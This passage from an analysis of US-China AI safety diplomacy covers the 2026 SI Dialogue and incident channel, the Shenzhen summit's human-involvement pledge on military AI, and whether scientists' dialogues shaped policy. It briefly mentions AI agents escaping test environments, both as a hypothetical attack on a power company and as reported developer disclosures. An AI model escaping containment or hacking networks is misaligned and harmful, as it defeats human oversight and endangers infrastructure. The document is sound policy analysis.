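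The clearest difference is the name. Washington called the first agreement the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for the technology. Beijing called it the AI dialogue, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Trump uses it for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the dialogue is only about future systems.

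The dates also differ slightly, with the White House promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promising it "in November". Both called it the "next" exchange, so they probably counted the New York talks as the first.

The incident channel was the more practical of the two agreements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". If an AI agent built by an American company escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation and help the power company stop the agent.

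Berkowitz pointed out, however, that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. These details matter because a government has reasons to stay silent. A warning would reveal a weakness in its own companies' systems, and the other side might not believe the incident was an accident. The channel also depends on AI companies promptly informing their own governments, which can't report incidents they don't know about.

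The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit, but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The United States expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Through the incident channel, each country would promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk,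 Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

Sharing test methods would be an advance on Geneva, where officials mostly described their policies to each other. It may be easier than agreeing on rules, because a better test for dangerous behaviour helps each country control its own companies. But some tests would be sensitive. A thorough test of whether a model can design a biological weapon, for example, could reveal a good deal about how to design one. Bessent said only that the United States expected the exchange, and did not say which methods it was willing to share.

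### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing hardware. The meeting still went ahead. As RSIS had predicted, chips remained a source of tension, but by 2026 the two governments could argue over them and discuss AI risk in the same week.

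Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a warm encounter that included a brief hug at the airport. At the summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

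Yet Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", which Trump did not define. The two positions are compatible, since a president can reject worldwide rules and still accept a few limits agreed with one rival. But they mark a change from September, when Trump wanted to leave AI as it was.

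Bessent described one such limit on CNBC the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If Bessent's account is accurate, this agreement is much broader than the Lima statement, because it would apply to conventional missile strikes and naval attacks as well as to nuclear weapons. But it may also be weaker, because the presidents affirmed human "control" in Lima, whereas Bessent spoke of humans being "involved". An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target chosen by a machine is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Bessent did not explain which military actions count as major, and a television interview is less reliable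 evidence of the terms than an agreed text.

Bessent had not softened his position on competition. In the same interview, he called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems. If Washington believes this, it has reason to discuss cyberattacks with Beijing, but also to withhold technical details that might help Chinese developers catch up.

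Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Reuters, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. The dialogue could take up the questions about early warning and advice left open in Lima. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

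By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the SI Dialogue. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised for November. There was also no public sign that the incident channel was operating. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce is set to expire on 10 January.

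## Do scientists' channels shape state policy?

Since March 2024, governments have done several things that resemble what the scientists asked for. China's ruling party called for oversight of AI safety four months after the Beijing dialogue. Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement four months after that, and in 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, which is similar to an idea in the Venice statement. But each government had other reasons to act, and a proposal can precede a policy without causing it. A good case for influence needs a policy that matches what the scientists proposed, a route from the scientists to the people who decided, and some sign that those people would otherwise have decided differently.

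### How influence could work

Scientists can give officials concepts that officials have no time to develop. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports participants' accounts of a separate unofficial dialogue on military AI. In one exercise, a fictional country's weapon killed another country's pilot because the weapon's algorithm failed. The group realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country could show how it had built and tested the weapon. A former US official who took part said this persuaded the Chinese side that broad principles were not enough. The group then drafted testing standards, and its American members discussed their plans with Pentagon officials before the May 2024 session.

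Scientists can also advise their own leaders, and this probably shapes policy more in China than in the United States. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, explains that Chinese academics sit on government advisory bodies and help develop policy, whereas technology executives often dominate the American debate. In 2021, a science ministry committee chaired by Xue Lan issued ethical norms that said AI must always be under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023, which is good evidence that an idea from a scholars' committee can reach China's top leaders. But Xue's committee wrote its norms two years before the first IDAIS meeting, so the example is better evidence for the influence of domestic advice than of international dialogue.

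Unofficial contact can also continue when governments stop talking. The US-China dialogue on AI and national security, which produced the shared glossary of terms, continued through the pandemic and after China cut off military contact in 2022. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run it since October 2019. According to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West.

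Unofficial talks do not guarantee that official ones will go well. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* said that participants in the unofficial talks had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. The governments met in Geneva a month later, after more than four years of unofficial talks. Ryan Hass, who co-wrote the article, called that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

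### The Cold War precedent

Supporters of scientists' dialogues often point to the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 eleven leading scientists and thinkers, including Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, signed a manifesto warning world leaders about nuclear weapons. Two years later, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and they kept meeting for decades. A smaller group of Soviet and American scientists held its own arms control talks in the 1960s.

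The strongest claim for these meetings concerns missile defence. During the 1960s, American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that a system for shooting down incoming missiles gives the other side a reason to build more missiles to get through it. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when US officials made it at a summit in 1967. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

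The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits the scientists with helping to change Soviet minds. He had Soviet documents and participants' recollections, far better evidence than anyone yet has for the AI dialogues. But there are other possible explanations for the change. The United States had started to build its own missile defences, so the Soviet government had reason to fear an expensive race that it might lose. American officials had also made the argument to Kosygin in person. The scientists may have helped the Soviet government understand the case for a treaty that it then signed mainly to avoid that race.

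Evangelista also argued that a centralised state is hard for outsiders to reach, but can change policy quickly once its leaders are persuaded. American scientists could reach officials more easily, but had to compete with Congress, the armed forces and many other interests. If his argument about centralised states holds for China, a few well-placed signatories such as Xue and Andrew Yao matter more than the number of signatories.

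Many of the scientists' larger hopes failed. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison of Harvard recall in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientific work on the atomic bomb, lost his security clearance after calling for radical controls on it. The Soviet Union also rejected an American plan to put nuclear weapons under an international authority. Kissinger and Allison think such plans failed because leading states would have had to give up some of their sovereignty. If they are right, the international audit proposed in Beijing has poor prospects, and an exchange of warnings has better ones.

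### The sceptics' case

Some critics doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities follow national goals. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, describes a hawkish camp in Washington that expects Beijing to use talks to look responsible and to delay binding rules while giving up very little.

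American participants accept part of this. The former official quoted by DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind, because their message would reach Beijing faster in an intelligence report. This is a good answer if the aim is to inform the Chinese government, but it does not show that Chinese scientists mean what they say.

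Their statements in China are better evidence of that. At the country's most prominent AI conference, in July 2024, Yao said that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. That was much blunter than anything Chinese leaders were saying, so Yao was probably not just repeating an official line. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has stayed closer to national interests. In a 2025 article, Fu defended open-source models, which many leading Chinese companies release, against Yoshua Bengio's warnings.

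Another worry is that Beijing will offer safety measures in exchange for chips. The Diplomat recommended a similar trade after the Geneva talks, arguing that a credible Chinese commitment to safety could gain China access to advanced hardware and benefit both countries. Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects any such bargain in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks a government that adopts safety measures as a half-hearted concession will carry them out poorly, and that Washington should walk away if Beijing only wants looser chip controls.

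MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose keeping export controls out of the talks. They point out that Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls, also supports cooperation on safety. There is little sign so far that dialogue has weakened the controls. The Beijing statement did not ask for looser controls, and Washington tightened them again days before the Shenzhen meeting.

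IDAIS also had weak links to Washington, since no American official signed the Beijing statement. China-US Focus found that most participants in other recent unofficial talks on AI were foreign policy and military specialists, with few scientists or people from industry. In 2023, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts twice in Geneva, with their governments' knowledge, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* observes that in both countries the people who know most about testing AI often lack political authority, and those with authority lack the expertise. A dialogue that included both technical experts and policy specialists would therefore be more useful.

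Like-minded people may also agree on things that their governments will never accept. Kimmel tested this in 2026 by asking two groups to rate 12 possible topics for official talks on AI safety. Seven former US officials who had negotiated with China thought only two had a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix flaws in open-source software. People involved in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

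The poll was tiny and Kimmel found many of the participants through personal contacts, but the result is what the sceptics would predict. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, partly answers them. He argues that unofficial groups explore ideas governments are free to ignore, so an unrealistic proposal does little harm. But a group that produces only unrealistic proposals will not change policy.

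### Chinese policy after March 2024

Chinese policy moved closer to the scientists' views after the Beijing dialogue, though some of the similarities are coincidental. On 16 March 2024, five days after the dialogue ended, a group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law that would require developers to register "critical AI systems" and test them every year. Registration was also one of the main demands in the Beijing statement. But the draft had 96 articles, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, so the scholars could hardly have written it in five days.

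The more important step came in July 2024, when the Communist Party's leaders set out their economic and social plans for the next five years. Their decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The phrase appears in a passage on public safety, near disaster relief and the prevention of biological threats, so Sheehan concluded that the party had large-scale dangers in mind and not just online content.

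The decision did not specify the dangers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and an official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not loss of control. A later article in the party's newspaper did call for research on "frontier safety technology". The decision therefore fits the scientists' concerns, but nothing in it is distinctive enough to trace back to the Beijing red lines.

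The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025, has much clearer links to the dialogue. Its leaders include Yao and Xue, and Fu announced it. All three had signed the Beijing statement. A document presented at the launch called for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early warning thresholds for systems that might cause a catastrophe, much as the scientists had in Beijing and Venice.

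Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, give most of the credit to a small group of Chinese experts with strong government and international connections, but they also describe many other influences. The experts wanted a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley Park. In June 2024, Chinese speakers at a Beijing Academy conference welcomed the idea during a panel with Max Tegmark, a US-based researcher. IDAIS was one of several places where these experts met foreign colleagues.

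The association also had little power. In mid-2025 it did not appear to have its own staff or budget, and unlike the British and American institutes it did not test models. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably supported it mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful, emphasising that Yao, Xue and a third leader, Zeng Yi, have all expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building such systems, is right about their views. But the government can give worried scientists a platform without adopting the policies they favour.

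Some signs suggest that the concern has spread. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of domestic safety commitments. A new roadmap for technical standards also showed growing concern about loss of control, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

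All this might have happened without the dialogues. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese policy shifts between control and growth as leaders reassess the country's technology and economy. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed that Chinese companies could build highly capable models, which gave Beijing its own reason to worry about them.

The main Chinese signatories were also interested in AI safety before they joined IDAIS. Fu had led work on a set of AI principles by 2019, and Yao was raising safety in public talks by about 2020. Singer and colleagues think international forums and statements made AI safety a more legitimate subject for Chinese policy. IDAIS may have helped the signatories in this way, since a joint text signed by several of the world's most famous computer scientists would have been useful to anyone arguing for AI safety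 in Beijing.

### Where the Lima statement came from

The Lima statement is a good test because it makes one simple commitment and several unofficial channels could be given some credit for it. It came eight months after the Beijing dialogue but deals with a different subject. The Beijing red line on weapons is about AI that helps people design them, and none of the five red lines covers who should decide to launch them. No public account places a Beijing signatory among the officials who negotiated the Lima statement.

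The idea was also older than the Beijing dialogue. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In February 2023 the United States included it in a proposed declaration on military AI, then removed it because some countries weren't ready to endorse it. That November, a China specialist quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) said the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with China. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staffer, called human control "the lowest-hanging fruit".

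Scientists' influence is therefore not needed to explain why the United States agreed to the statement. China's agreement is harder to explain. China had said nothing in public on the question by May 2024, according to The Diplomat, and it reportedly spent months resisting nuclear arms talks of any kind, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. American officials kept pressing China. The State Department publicly urged it to make the commitment that May, and a White House memo restated the American rule a month before Lima.

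The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is the unofficial channel most likely to have shaped state policy. By April 2024 its two teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which is almost exactly what the presidents affirmed seven months later. The dialogue also had connections to both governments. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden. Fu Ying had helped to start the dialogue and leads the Tsinghua centre that runs it. If Fu helped bring the idea to the Chinese government, she probably did so through this dialogue rather than through IDAIS.

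In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025), Kahl claimed only that the participants were proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle already agreed on in the dialogue. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and traced the progress to the teams' glossary of AI terms. That seems unlikely, because the first six terms they discussed included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality" but none specifically about nuclear weapons.

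MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that either government needed persuading. In their view, both already thought that humans should control nuclear weapons and negotiated only when and where to say so. If so, the dialogue did not change Chinese nuclear policy. It may still have shown Beijing that it could make the statement without being drawn into wider arms control talks, which would be a small but useful influence.

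Kissinger's contacts with Xi are a weaker explanation. BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* reported that Kissinger met Xi in July 2023 as a private citizen. He also met China's defence minister, a month after Beijing refused to let the minister meet the US defence secretary, according to the same article. Officials said AI came up on the trip, Newser's *Kissinger Gets a Warm Welcome From Xi Jinping* reported.

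In an article that October, Kissinger and Allison urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI around the time of their November summit and to set up an advisory group of scientists from both countries. At Woodside a month later, the presidents agreed to hold talks on AI. But a participant in the Thailand dialogue told DefenseScoop that unofficial talks had put AI on the Woodside agenda, so Kissinger was not the only possible source of the idea. Kissinger died two weeks after the summit, and the article did not propose the commitment that the presidents made in Lima a year later.

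The most likely explanation is that American officials supplied the proposal and kept pressing for it, while the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue may have made it easier for China to accept. There is no visible evidence that the Beijing dialogue contributed. Chinese records could change this account, as Soviet records did for missile defence, but they may stay closed for decades.

### The 2026 agreements

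In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would resume talks on AI. The main cause was probably Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point, and ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* also credits Mythos with putting AI safety back on the agenda. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China.

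The scientists who met in London later in April were worried about the same thing. They and the governments were both facing a sudden increase in AI's hacking abilities, so they could have reached similar conclusions without influencing each other, even though the scientists' statement came shortly before the summit and matched part of its subject.

The incident channel agreed in September is closer to what the scientists had proposed, since their 2024 Venice statement called for incident reporting and contingency plans. The need became obvious in the summer of 2026, when, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), four American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, revealed that AI agents had broken out of the closed environments used to test the agents' hacking skills. These disclosures came too late to explain why the presidents agreed to talk in May, but they may explain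 why the September agreement included a channel for incidents.

Outside experts had also suggested how officials might handle such incidents. Shortly before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposed regular meetings modelled partly on an existing arrangement for military safety at sea. In China, Xiao, who had helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, pointed to the growing number of incidents and found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Neither government has said where it got the idea for the channel, so the Venice statement is only one possible source.

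In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The appeal came two months after Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, so it did not cause that decision. It may have added to the pressure for results in September, but the two governments agreed only to exchange views and report incidents, not to develop tools for slowing AI down.

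The employees had much that the Beijing signatories lacked, including senior positions at the American companies that build the most advanced systems. They still did not get what they asked for, which suggests that better access to Washington would not have been enough to win support for the more demanding Beijing proposals. Sheehan expects each government to make its most important AI safety decisions at home, out of self-interest, and to use dialogue mainly to learn what the other is doing. The 2026 agreements fit that view because both countries benefit from a warning about a runaway AI agent, and neither has to slow its own companies to give one.
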